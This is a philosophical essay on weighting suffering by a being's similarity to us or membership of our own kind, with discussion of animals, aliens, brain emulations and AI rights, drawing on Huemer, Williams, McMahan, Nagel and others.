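A weight function is a rule that turns degree of similarity into the weight given to a unit of suffering. Let *s* now stand for similarity, and not for how bad the suffering is, as it did in the earlier formula. It runs from 0, for a being that has nothing in common with the one judging, to 1, for a perfect duplicate. Let *w* be the weight. There are three simple ways to get from one to the other:

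- Proportional: *w* = *s*
- Steep: *w* = *s*^*k*, where *k* is greater than 1
- Threshold: *w* = 0 if *s* is below some cut-off *t*, and *w* = 1 otherwise

Only the proportional function strictly fits the definition of the similarity view, but supporters of the view could adopt any of these functions. The table shows the weights each function gives, with *k* = 5 and *t* = 0.6.

| Similarity (*s*) | Proportional | Steep | Threshold |
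|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0 |

If creatures with a similarity of 0.1 are each in as much pain as one human, it takes ten of them for their pain to count as much as the human's under the proportional function. It takes 100,000 under the steep function, and no number is enough under the threshold function.

Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversation suggest that these differences might not matter much in practice. If Tomasik's weights fell steeply enough, and he rounded the smallest to zero, he might agree with Muehlhauser about most real creatures. This leaves open how steeply the weights would have to fall.

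The universe contains about 10^80 electrons. Tomasik gives no numerical estimate of their moral weight, but if we treat his illustrative 0.01% as a similarity of 0.0001, the proportional function gives them the combined weight of about 10^76 humans. Reducing that to the weight of one human requires a *k* of 20, because 0.0001 to the power of 20 is 10^−80. But with *k* at 20, a near-duplicate of you, with a similarity of 0.9, gets a weight of only 0.12.

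A threshold avoids this problem but creates a sudden jump. If the cut-off is 0.6, a creature at 0.59 counts for nothing and a very similar creature at 0.61 counts in full. An S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and rises quickly in the middle, would soften the jump.

Someone who accepts a threshold might not hold the similarity view. Above the threshold, every being's suffering counts equally. If the threshold marks the point at which a mind becomes able to suffer, this person holds the impartial view, along with a strict opinion about which beings can suffer. This seems a fair reading of Bensinger.

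### What similarity measures

We can't apply any of these functions until we know how to measure *s*. We could measure it by similarity in anatomy, algorithms (the steps by which a mind processes information) or behaviour, or by shared ancestry.

Whether an octopus or an emulation of a human brain is more similar to us depends on the measure. The emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of one person's brain in detail. The octopus has neurons, eyes and a mouth, and the emulation has none of these, so on a measure of anatomy we might give the octopus 0.3 and the emulation 0. The emulation processes information almost exactly as a human does, so on a measure of algorithms we might give it 0.99 and the octopus 0.2. These scores are made up, but each measure would rank the two in this order. If both are in equal pain, we can relieve only one, and our concern should be proportional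 to similarity, then we should help the octopus on the first measure and the emulation on the second.

The emulation's behaviour is probably also more like ours than the octopus's is, since it could beg for help in English if someone gave it a voice. Ancestry is harder to compare. The octopus is a very distant cousin of ours. The emulation has no biological ancestors, but it is a copy of someone who has them, so we could call it either our closest relative or no relative at all.

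Real systems can also be similar to humans in one respect and less similar in another. In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Bensinger compares chickens with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Chickens are related to humans, but he writes that GPT-3 is more humanlike in some other respects, though he doesn't believe it is sentient. One commenter on the post mentions the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who ties consciousness to a brain's model of its own attention. Graziano thinks octopuses are about as likely as not to be conscious and is very sceptical that fish are, although fish are much more closely related to us.

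A machine could also behave just as a human would while using a different algorithm, such as looking up every response in a giant table. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Muehlhauser would not care about such a machine.

Tomasik suggested comparing the number of neurons in insects and humans, or the square root of that number, as a rough guide to how conscious they are. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about a million, so the bee gets roughly 1/86,000 of the human's score by number and roughly 1/300 by square root. Taking the square root is the same as setting *k* at one half, so we can turn a steep function into a gentle one by changing the scale on which we measure similarity. "In proportion to similarity" has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the scale, and nobody has given a good reason for choosing one scale over another.

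If we learned that suffering is bad from our own case, a supporter of the similarity view should presumably measure similarity in whatever makes our suffering hurt, not in number of arms or ancestry. This creates a serious problem for the view, because an alien whose pain is exactly as bad as a human's is already like the human in the respect that makes suffering bad. Its similarity is therefore 1, and its pain gets full weight. To discount that pain, a supporter has to bring in some other kind of likeness and explain why it should affect how much a pain matters.

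### The slide towards egoism

If your concern should follow similarity, then you should matter more to yourself than other people do, because the being most like you is you as you are now. People who share your temperament and background should also matter more to you than people who don't. Hume's examples of resemblance included character, country and language, but few people would defend giving a foreigner's toothache less weight because he speaks a different language.

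Tomasik observes that someone who cares only about what is in his own head might not even care about his distant future, because his brain will have changed by then. Suppose that a 25-year-old woman has a similarity of 0.8 to the person she will be at 75. On this view, with *k* at 20, she should give her pain at 75 a weight of about 0.01, so she would have almost no reason to prevent it. A stranger of her own age who thought like her could matter to her much more than her 75-year-old self.

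A supporter can answer that nobody has to choose such a steep function. Tomasik doesn't think egoism follows, since most of us extend our concern beyond ourselves and the only question is how far. This is true, but the view gives no reason to stop at any particular point. A function that is flat across all humans and then declines would give the answers most people want, but it would need some other justification.

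The supporter could instead say that the woman should care about her future self because they are the same person, however much she changes. That is sensible, but it means concern can rest on something other than similarity. Once we accept one such relation, we have to consider others, such as family or loyalty to a group.

It might be better to measure similarity to a typical human instead of to the person judging. Everyone would then assign the same weights, and the view would no longer lead towards egoism. But a human with a very unusual brain would still count for less, and defenders of the view would need to explain why the typical human is the standard. If they answer "because we are human", they are relying on the own-kind view.

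### Huemer's graph

The philosopher Michael Huemer raised a different objection in October 2016, during a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about factory farming. He suspects that people choose how to weight the pain of others to suit themselves. He was criticizing a curve that relates the badness of a pain to the sufferer's intelligence, but the objection also applies to weighting pain by the sufferer's similarity to us.

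Huemer drew the curve that he thought Caplan needed to relate a being's intelligence to how much its pain matters. The curve starts almost flat, then rises steeply, by a factor of about a million, somewhere between a typical cow and a typical human, because otherwise the pain of billions of farm animals would still matter a great deal. It then flattens again, because otherwise Einstein's pain would matter far more than an ordinary person's, and much cleverer aliens could justifiably torture us for minor amusements.

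This view again produces the S-shaped curve. Huemer grants that the view is consistent but can't think of any explanation for the two bends. Bias would explain them easily, since the steep part falls right between the animals we like to eat and us. He imagines a defender of slavery who draws a similar graph for skin colour, with a sudden drop just beyond the shade of a suntanned European. Nobody would accept the defender's claim that he simply sees this to be true.

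Some readers of Huemer's post objected to his horizontal axis. David Friedman pointed out that there is no obvious scale for comparing the intelligence of a human and an ant. Others argued that Einstein and an average person would be in almost the same place on any scale wide enough to include a cow. If so, the curve doesn't need to flatten out to keep the two people equal.

That seems right about Einstein, but it doesn't help with the much cleverer aliens. And if there is no proper scale, Caplan's side can't show that its curve is natural either. The similarity view has the same problem, as the example of the bee's neurons showed.

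The similarity view can explain better than the curve Huemer criticised why much cleverer aliens shouldn't get more weight than we do. They are unlike us, so they get less. On this view, weight peaks at the person judging and falls on both sides. But this makes the charge of bias worse, because everyone puts the peak at themselves, and the aliens could use the same rule to ignore us.

A supporter might reply, correctly, that a convenient belief can still be true. Huemer's argument doesn't show that the curve is false. It does show that we shouldn't put much trust in our intuition that animals matter far less than we do, if we would probably have that intuition even if it were false. For many people, that intuition is the main evidence for the curve.

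Huemer thinks it more natural to say that pains can be more or less conscious, and that less conscious pains are less bad. A headache, for example, is less bad when you distract yourself from it. He suggests that cows may be less conscious than we are in general, which would make their pains less bad, but he finds it implausible that a human's pain is a million times worse than a similar pain in a cow. His view also implies that a baby's pain is somewhat less bad in itself than an adult's. He accepts this, though he notes that babies are easier to hurt.

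This view is about how much a creature suffers, so it is compatible with the impartial view. The alien's pain is as bad as the human's, so it would count as much. One reader, Benjamin Kennedy, complained that Huemer had only changed the label on the axis, and proposed a view much closer to the similarity view. He thinks we find pain bad to the extent that the creature is humanlike and close to us, which is why people protect dogs, eat cows and squash bugs. This is quite plausible as a description of how people feel, but Kennedy says he doesn't care whether pain is actually bad, so he isn't really offering a reason to give the cow's pain less weight.

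### Animals that are never similar enough

The legal scholar Gary Francione objects to what he calls the "similar minds" approach, in which animals earn moral consideration by having humanlike mental abilities. He argues in the Abolitionist Approach's *Only Sentience Matters* (2012) that animals can never meet this standard, because people will decide that they aren't similar enough, however similar they turn out to be. He points to the great apes, which people still exploit despite having long known that they are very much like humans.

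Francione also thinks that similarity is the wrong test. He argues that intelligence may matter when we award a scholarship, but is irrelevant to whether we may take someone's organs by force. Like Singer, he compares the preference for beings similar to ourselves to racism. In his view, sentience alone is enough to give us a duty not to use an animal as a resource.

Much of the complaint about apes concerns people who don't follow their own principle. Someone who honestly weighted pain in proportion to similarity would give a chimpanzee's pain a good deal of weight, and would have to give it more if scientists discovered further similarities. Francione's charge applies better to views that set a threshold of similarity. If nobody fixes the threshold in advance, anyone who stands to lose by including apes can raise it a little whenever apes come close to meeting it.

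But even an honest version of the view can disadvantage the animals we use most. Francione notes that a psychology programme about "almost human" animals left out chickens and cows. Chickens don't seem very humanlike, so most measures of similarity would give their suffering a low weight, although we keep and kill them in huge numbers.

### Likeness as the wrong reason

In *Working with and for Animals*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2017) criticises what she calls the "So Like Us" approach. She associates it with Steven Wise, a lawyer who sought limited rights for chimpanzees in court. Wise argued that the law should not treat great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins as mere things, because they are self-aware, can direct their own lives and are much like humans in other ways.

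Nussbaum thinks this approach keeps the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top. It extends concern to a few more species but does nothing for the rest, including pigs and chickens. The ranking also depends on which abilities we choose to compare. Humans do best on the tests of intelligence and language that they invented, but birds are much better at remembering distant places, and many animals have a keener sense of smell.

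Looking for likeness to humans can also lead us to focus on the wrong things. A documentary about Wise's campaign shows a gorilla making the sign for "sad" while watching a film in which a child says goodbye to its family. Nussbaum calls this a pet trick. Apes have their own ways of expressing emotion to one another, and they don't use human sign language when no humans are around. We learn something about the gorilla from the trick, but little about what matters in its life.

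Nussbaum accepts that Wise had practical reasons for starting with the most humanlike animals. He was trying to persuade judges, and he spoke of "kicking the first door open". A supporter of the similarity view could add that being like us doesn't make an animal better, so a similarity measure puts humans at the centre rather than at the top. A bird with a superb memory for places would not rank lower because of it. The criticism of the ladder therefore does not fully apply to the similarity view.

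Nussbaum's objection that likeness is the wrong thing to look for is harder to answer. In 55 BC the Roman leader Pompey staged a fight between men and elephants. The trapped elephants seemed to plead with the crowd through gestures and cries, and the crowd rose and cursed Pompey. Cicero wrote that people felt the elephants had something in common with humans. As Nussbaum tells the story, it is an early case of people being moved by likeness, and Hume's account of sympathy explains it well. But if the elephants had suffered just as much without humanlike gestures or cries, the crowd might have gone on enjoying the show, even though it would have been no more justified in doing so.

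Similarity may help us notice suffering without being what makes it matter. A person who helps an elephant only because it reminds her of herself seems to overlook the reason to help, which is that the elephant is in pain. Supporters of the similarity view can reply that if things matter only because someone cares about them, and the minds we care about are those like our own, then there may be no further reason for her to overlook.

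## The view that we may put our own kind first

A mother who can save only one of two drowning children is allowed to save her own, even if the other child looks and thinks more like her, because what counts is that the first child is hers. The own-kind view extends this reasoning from families to kinds, such as species.

An alien with human emotions and a brain much like ours would get nearly full moral weight on the similarity view but could still be an outsider on the own-kind view. Much of the own-kind view's appeal is that it includes every human. Singer's point about infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities is a problem for anyone who ties moral status to intelligence, but not for someone who ties it to being one of our own kind.

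### Reasons that depend on who is acting

The mother's special reason to save her child is agent-relative, meaning that it applies only to people in a particular relation. A stranger on the riverbank has a reason to save a child, but no special reason to save hers. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) contrasts agent-relative reasons with agent-neutral ones, which could apply to anyone, and accepts that family ties create agent-relative reasons.

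McMahan uses the example of a visiting Martian to separate the own-kind view from an argument that people often confuse with it. Some philosophers, including Carl Cohen and John Finnis, hold that every human has a high moral status because humans are rational by nature, even if a particular human never will be. If they are right, the Martian would have to respect that status too. But if our only reason to care for a severely impaired human is that we belong to the same species, the Martian doesn't share that reason. It would have to treat that human well only out of respect for the people who care, as it would with someone's pet.

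On the own-kind view, a bystander, whether human or alien, has an extra reason to relieve the pain of their own kind. This doesn't imply that a human's pain is worse than an alien's. A human and an alien bystander might get in each other's way, but they needn't disagree about morality, just as two parents can agree that each should look after their own child first.

Few people defend the view in this pure form. In The New York Review of Books, Peter Singer observes that people often assume that species itself justifies a preference but rarely argue for it, and that some who seem to argue for it are really appealing to other human characteristics. Braus (2025) makes such an appeal in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*. He ranks humans as a species above other animals partly because they have an unusually broad instinct to relieve suffering. But he accepts that angels who relieved suffering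 more reliably would rank above us, so his ranking doesn't depend on which species is our own.

### Nozick's principle

The American political philosopher Robert Nozick stated the own-kind view in "About Mammals and People", his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. Regan had argued that many animals have the same inherent value as people. According to *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn 2017), Nozick wondered whether simply being human might command special respect "only from other humans". This would follow from a principle that members of any species may give their fellows more weight than a neutral view would, so Martians could favour Martians too.

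Nozick admitted that nobody had a theory of why species matters, but he thought this was because nobody had spent much time looking for one. Milburn (2018) reports in *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan* that, three decades later, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that people had since looked, and that the lack of a convincing reason suggested there wasn't one.

Nozick suggested that we see every human, however impaired, as part of human history, achievement and family life, and that we see animals against a different background. He thought the moral difference might lie in these two "rich tapestries" as wholes and not in any single trait. But he worried that scoundrels could also excuse themselves by claiming that some differences are too complicated to state. He was right to worry, since a slave-owner could have said the same about Europe and Africa. Milburn calls the arguments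 poor and adds that Nozick recognised this. Nozick's principle is a clear statement of the view, but it doesn't explain why we should put our species first and not our nation or all mammals.

### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, offers a much fuller defence. Critics of speciesism often suppose that anyone who favours humans must think that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe. Williams denies that the universe has a point of view. People who favour humans need only think that humans are more important *to us*, which he finds hardly surprising. (Whether suffering itself is bad only relative to someone who cares is a further question.)

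He makes the same point against philosophers who base moral status on traits such as self-awareness and rationality rather than on species. These traits have no cosmic importance either. We value them, but we also value being human, so he sees no reason why only the traits should count.

Williams thinks favouring humans differs from racism and sexism. Racists and sexists seldom treated "he's black" or "she's a woman" as a complete reason. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people and women had weaker minds or morals. But we openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are.

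The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could use race in the same way, without inventing any facts. Grau (2016) replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, not how they must work. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the objection. A racist who told no lies and simply said "I look after my own" would still act wrongly, so the absence of lies can't be what makes it acceptable to favour humans. Williams concedes that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

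Williams also points out that animals can't answer back. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. How we should treat them is the only question that could arise about animals. But intelligent aliens could answer back, and Williams uses them to test the view.

Williams imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to manage us and painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to a people such as the Basques defending their identity against a larger group. He concludes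 that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, but rarely need to spell out because no other creature on Earth could appeal to loyalty to *its* species.

Williams then considers a harder case, in which the aliens conclude, after careful study, that things will never go well in our part of the universe until we are gone. Humans who had given up all loyalty to their species might have to agree, and would have to suspect that any reluctance they felt was one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

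Most readers will side with the humans, but they needn't do so out of loyalty to their species. People can defend their lives without thinking their lives matter more than anyone else's. They can also believe that nobody may wipe out a population for the greater good. We would presumably also object if the aliens planned to remove a harmless species on some distant planet, although we don't belong to that species. The example is a serious problem for people who think only total welfare matters, but someone could hold the impartial view and still resist the aliens.

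The comparison with the Basques also has a weakness. Williams notes that critically minded people tend to approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones. Humans would be subordinate to the aliens but are dominant over chickens, so sympathy for the human resisters gives little support to favouring humans over chickens.

Williams attacks the impartial view more directly by asking what it would be like to be the ideal observer many utilitarians imagine, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that he considers only suffering and ignores happiness, a charge Grau rejects. But Singer and Savulescu seem to have a point, since an observer who also took on the world's pleasures might well want to preserve the planet. In any case, treating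 two equal pains as equally important doesn't require feeling every pain there is, just as a doctor can treat patients in order of need without sharing their pain.

### Relations instead of species

Francis and Norman argue in *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others* (1978) that people may give a human interest more weight than an equally intense animal interest because humans communicate, trade, form political communities and raise children with one another.

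Communication, as they define it, requires both sides to understand that they are communicating. A silkworm moth that releases a scent to attract a mate doesn't qualify, but a baby who smiles back at a parent does. People who communicate can share one another's hopes and justify their actions to one another. Trade requires people to treat each other as independent agents. Humans cheat one another, for example, but can't normally cheat an animal. A dog that gives up a ball for a biscuit is only imitating trade, though a shepherd and a sheepdog may really cooperate. Negotiation between political communities links their members, and babies grow up within families into all the other relations.

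This gives Francis and Norman a better answer to the comparison with racism than Williams has, because human relations cross racial lines. Even apartheid, which was meant to prevent mixed families, hardly stopped black and white South Africans from communicating and trading.

But their account changes who counts as our own. An alien that argued and traded with us would belong to the network, while a human infant born without most of its brain would be at its edge or outside it. Francis and Norman also consider civilisations that nobody has yet encountered, "on this or other planets", and accept that our obligations to them might be no stronger than our obligations to animals.

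This is hard to believe about humans we haven't met yet. If explorers met an isolated tribe for the first time, few of us would say that the tribe members' pain became more important once the explorers had spoken with them.

A critic could also say that we ought to build closer relations with outsiders, not discount their interests because we lack such relations. Francis and Norman answer that we can't build them with most animals, and ask readers to imagine teaching language to a chicken. That seems right about chickens, but it doesn't excuse people who could talk to an alien and choose not to.

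### Which relations justify partiality?

McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species can justify partiality. Nearly everyone accepts that being someone's parent can justify it, but hardly anyone thinks that two creatures owe each other anything extra because both are animals. Most people now regard shared race as a pernicious basis for loyalty. He asks which of these relations shared species most resembles.

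Being human is a matter of ancestry, genes or the capacity to interbreed. Sharing a species isn't a close personal relation like that of parent and child. Nor is it like sharing a culture, which involves sharing values, since some humans are so severely impaired that they can't share our values any more than animals can. McMahan argues that shared species, like shared race, is a purely biological relation, and he finds it hard to see how such a relation could matter in itself. If it justified putting our own species first, it would seem to justify putting our own race first too.

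A defender could reply that a parent's relation to a child is also biological. But adoptive parents have the same special reasons, so biology doesn't seem to be what matters there. The defender could also say that the biological differences between species are much greater than those between races. That is true, but it makes the size of the difference what matters, which brings back the similarity view.

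The philosopher Stephen Mulhall argues that "human being" is more than a biological idea. He holds that to see someone as human is to see a fellow creature who shares, or will share, a common life with language and culture, or who can't share it because of a misfortune that might happen to any of us. McMahan answers that if sharing a life is what counts, it shouldn't matter why someone can't share it. Some dogs also take a larger part in human life than some humans can. The philosopher George Pitcher described two dogs that he and his partner took in as their "surrogate children", and a guide dog has a job in human society.

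People can also share a life to a greater or lesser degree, so the problem of race returns. McMahan imagines an African tribe whose language and customs are utterly alien to him, and many of whose members have sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited disease he believes he was never at risk of. On Mulhall's account, the tribe's sick members would have a weaker claim on him than people with whom he shares more but whose misfortunes are less serious.

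McMahan objects to the view that impaired people are our fellow creatures simply because we treat them as such. Many societies used to neglect them in dismal institutions, and on this view their moral status would have been lower then, which can't be right. The philosopher Cora Diamond writes that we learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where we eat animals. McMahan replies that our concepts may carry our ancestors' moral views, but we can change those concepts. Many earlier societies, for example, saw no more reason to respect the corpses of other tribes than those of animals.

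He also considers whether loyalty to our species might be useful because it encourages us to look after the most vulnerable humans. He doubts that this benefit outweighs the harm, because far more animals suffer from our disregard than impaired humans benefit from our loyalty.

McMahan makes a strong case that merely belonging to the same species is nothing like parenthood. His argument has less force against Francis and Norman, who appeal to relations such as conversation and trade, which aren't merely biological. But the boundaries of those relations don't match the boundary of the human species, so they can't justify putting every human ahead of every non-human.

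### The objection from otherness

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) consider the own-kind view as an objection to giving rights to AI systems that can reason much as humans do and can feel joy and suffering. They call this the objection from otherness.

One version of this view draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people are in a state of war until they agree to submit to a common authority. If different species are in that state, aliens who killed us for their own benefit would do nothing wrong, and neither would we if we killed them. Another version, based on circles of concern, is that we owe most to our family, less to neighbours, still less to foreigners, and perhaps nothing to anyone outside our species.

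Schwitzgebel and Garza find the extreme versions of this view odious. They think we can't excuse torturing an intelligent, conscious alien by saying it isn't one of us. They also reject the milder claim that species matters somewhat. They imagine artificial people who live among us and have the same psychology and relationships as everyone else. No one, including the artificial people themselves, knows they are artificial. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the truth came out, it would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's moral status.

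This is persuasive, especially if you imagine one of them is an old friend. But an old friend is already part of our social life, so the example doesn't show that an alien stranger has as strong a claim on us as a human stranger. Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves allow that social relationships might affect moral status directly.

Special relations can also favour outsiders. Schwitzgebel and Garza, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, think that makers have special duties to the minds they create. They argue that we would probably owe more to a humanlike AI system we had made than to human strangers. Its makers might therefore have an agent-relative reason to put it ahead of a member of their own species.

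### Favouring and harming

A father may save his own child first, but he may not torture the neighbour's child to spare his own a headache. Being a father gives him an extra reason to help his child, but it doesn't cancel the other child's claim not to be hurt. McMahan holds that our basic reasons not to kill or harm individuals come from their own characteristics, not from their relation to us. If so, those reasons apply to outsiders too.

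Even when a bystander is only choosing whom to help, giving extra weight to humans can justify only so much. If we may count a human's pain ten times as much as an alien's, we still may not put it ahead of alien pain a thousand times as bad. We would need an enormous multiplier, or an absolute priority for humans, to put a human's pinprick ahead of an alien's torture. Nozick's principle leaves open how much extra weight is legitimate.

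According to Milburn, Nozick nevertheless wrote in the same review that animals have some inherent value, so people may not treat them however they please. Nine years earlier, in *Constraints and Animals*, he had written that "Animals count for something." He was a vegetarian, and he concluded in 1974 that the extra benefits Americans got from eating animals didn't justify the practice.

Williams treats concern for animals as part of being humane, and grants that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. But he says that if aliens proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. That is a case of self-defence, so it doesn't justify hurting aliens who threaten nobody. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and says he does not want to excuse animal suffering. He even allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have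 a higher moral status than a human, though he doesn't try to say how much weight being human should carry.

Francis and Norman agree that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make animals suffer, and they call intensive farming disgracefully cruel. But they would permit more than Nozick did. They see no general objection to killing animals painlessly for food. They want stricter scrutiny of animal experiments, but would allow some that save no lives, such as research on sleeping pills and food preservatives. They argue that such research serves important human interests, but don't say how much pain those interests can justify.

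## Whether suffering is bad in itself or only relative to someone who cares

People who give less weight to pain in minds unlike ours sometimes argue that nothing is good or bad unless somebody cares about it. Humans care most about minds like their own, or about their own kind, so on this view pain in other minds is less bad, or not bad at all. The idea is at least as old as Thomas Hobbes, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), believed that a thing's goodness consists in someone's desire for it. If he was right, supporters of the impartial view seem to be mistaken in thinking that pain is bad regardless of who is judging it.

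The claim is hard to assess, partly because "bad in itself" can mean two things.

### Two distinctions

Someone with a headache wants a pill as a means to relief, and wants relief for its own sake. The pill therefore has instrumental value, and relief has final value.

Where a thing's value comes from is a separate question. Its value is intrinsic if it comes from what the thing is in itself, and extrinsic if it comes from the thing's relation to something else, such as a person who cares about it.

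The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that something can have final value, meaning that it is valued for its own sake, without having that value intrinsically. Philosophers had often assumed otherwise. One of her examples is a mink coat. People who want one won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer, so they value it partly for its own sake. But its value is still extrinsic, because nobody would care about coats if humans didn't feel the cold.

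The standard definition of intrinsic value comes from G. E. Moore's *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), which says that whether a thing has such value, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". It follows that a thing's intrinsic value can't vary with its circumstances, and that two things exactly alike must have the same amount.

Moore also warned against confusing "intrinsic" with "objective". Suppose "better" meant "better fitted to survive". One type of human could then be objectively better than another, whatever anyone felt about it, but not intrinsically better, because a change of climate could reverse the ranking without changing either type.

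Similarity to the human brain is like fitness in this respect. A scientist could measure it objectively once someone had fixed the scale. But if human brains had evolved to be more like the alien's, the similarity view would give the alien's pain more weight, even though nothing about the alien would be different. A human would also give the same pain a low weight, while another alien would give it a high one. So the weights can't measure intrinsic badness in Moore's sense.

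Moore's definition doesn't establish the impartial view, however. It implies only that things exactly alike must have equal value, and two pains can be equally bad for those who feel them but differ in other ways. Someone could hold that neurons make a pain intrinsically worse. To be consistent, they would have to keep believing it even if a surgeon found silicon in their own skull. I doubt many people who favour minds like their own would do that.

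Moore had earlier proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. We can apply a similar test to suffering by imagining a universe that contains only one alien, in agony. Most people would say it would be better if the agony stopped. A sceptic can answer that we are still judging that universe by our own concerns, and the test can't rule this out. But even in that universe, the alien cares about its own pain.

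### The pen and the dress

Shelly Kagan gives another example of extrinsic final value, the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of its history, even though it has already served its purpose. An identical pen from the same box would have no such value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers cherish the dress itself, as well as finding it useful for feeling close to her.

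Suppose a woman cares about an alien's pain only because it resembles her own. On her view, the pain's badness is extrinsic, since it depends on that resemblance. But she can still want the pain to stop for its own sake, rather than to calm her nerves or earn the alien's thanks, so it would be unfair to complain that she is concerned only about herself.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard that final value can be extrinsic, but they think she conflates two ideas of where value comes from: the features that make a thing valuable, and whatever gives those features their importance. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but human convention makes those positions matter. Similarly, pain might be bad because of how it feels, with human concern making that feeling matter. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen would call the badness intrinsic in that case, because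 it depends on what the pain is like, even though human concern gives rise to it.

The similarity view has trouble explaining why an alien's pain should count for less than ours if it hurts just as much. Resemblance might explain only how we came to care about pain, as it does in Hume's account of sympathy. If we now care about the hurt itself, the alien's pain has the feature we care about, and we have no grounds to count it for less. To justify doing so, someone would have to make resemblance part of what she cares about, so that she objects to pain like her own rather than to pain in general.

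She then faces the earlier objection that likeness is the wrong reason to help, and the other main objections still apply. She has to say which likeness counts and on what scale, and her concern for her older self shrinks as that self grows less like her. This is so whether she values the alien's relief as an end or as a means.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker denies that objects like Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress have final value. He argues that the pen matters because of what it helped to bring about, and the dress because of Diana's life. If she had been a villain, the dress would have a different value. He says that something doesn't have value for its own sake if its value depends on the value of something else. He thinks the pen and the dress have sentimental value instead.

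If Tucker is right, and the alien's pain matters because the woman's own pain matters and the alien's is like it, then its badness is derivative too, roughly as a keepsake's value is. She could avoid this by saying that resemblance to her counts directly, but then she has to explain why it counts without appealing to the importance of her own pain. Even if Tucker is right, she may sincerely care about the alien's pain for its own sake, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that valuing something as an end doesn't show that it is valuable as an end.

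Neither distinction captures a further difference between pens and aliens. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post, adds the question of whether we have reasons to act on a thing's behalf. A curator may protect the pen for its own sake, but hardly on its behalf, since nothing goes well or badly for a pen. Things do go badly for the alien, so if it has moral status, we should help it on its own behalf. Someone who valued its relief only as a collector values a pen would miss this reason to help.

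### Nagel and the man in the next bed

Everyone agrees that the alien's pain is bad *for the alien*, but people dispute whether this gives anyone else a reason to care. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a villain whose health is good for him, though we might deny that it is good in any sense that should make us favour it.

Thomas Nagel thinks pain gives everyone a reason to want it relieved, not only the person who feels it. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980), he considers a man groaning in the next bed and someone who asks how that man's pain could give anyone else a reason to want him to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question "crazy", since the reason is that pain is awful, and the man's pain is as awful as anyone else's.

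Nagel had given a longer argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, summarises. With the help of an example that Ayars, in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, takes from the same book, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A stranger is standing on your broken toe. You don't merely dislike this, you resent it.
2. Your resentment implies that the stranger has a reason to move, which is that it hurts you.
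3. To the stranger, you are just somebody or other. So your pain must give the stranger a reason because it is somebody's pain, and not because it is yours.
4. So somebody else's pain gives you a reason too.

Nagel later decided that this reasoning doesn't apply to everything people want. Someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but nobody else has a reason to help. He kept the conclusion for pain, though, writing in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that "suffering is a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer".

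None of this reasoning depends on having a human brain. An alien that resented our standing on its foot could use the argument from resentment against us. A fish presumably can't resent anything, so it couldn't make that argument, but the remark about the man in the next bed applies to any creature whose pain is awful.

Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that equal awfulness doesn't show that everyone has a reason to stop the pain. Nagel would first have to show that the awfulness is agent-neutral, that is, bad from anyone's position and not just the sufferer's. An egoist could agree that someone else's pain is exactly as awful for them as yours is for you and still ask why you should do anything about it, and calling that question crazy doesn't answer it.

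I think egoists can use Carlson's objection, but supporters of the similarity view can't. They already accept that a stranger's pain gives them a reason to help, so they accept the step from "awful for him" to "a reason for me". They still need to explain why that step is harder to justify when brains are less alike, even if the suffering is equally awful, and Carlson's objection doesn't explain this.

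Another doubt is about why pain is bad even for the person in pain. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for objectivists*, argues that nobody has yet given a plausible alternative to the view that our desires give us our reasons in matters of mere taste, such as preferring one flavour to another. Perhaps pain is similar, and a sensation is bad only because whoever feels it wants it to stop. Badness would then be relative to someone who cares, but that someone is the sufferer, and the alien wants its agony to stop as much as any human would.

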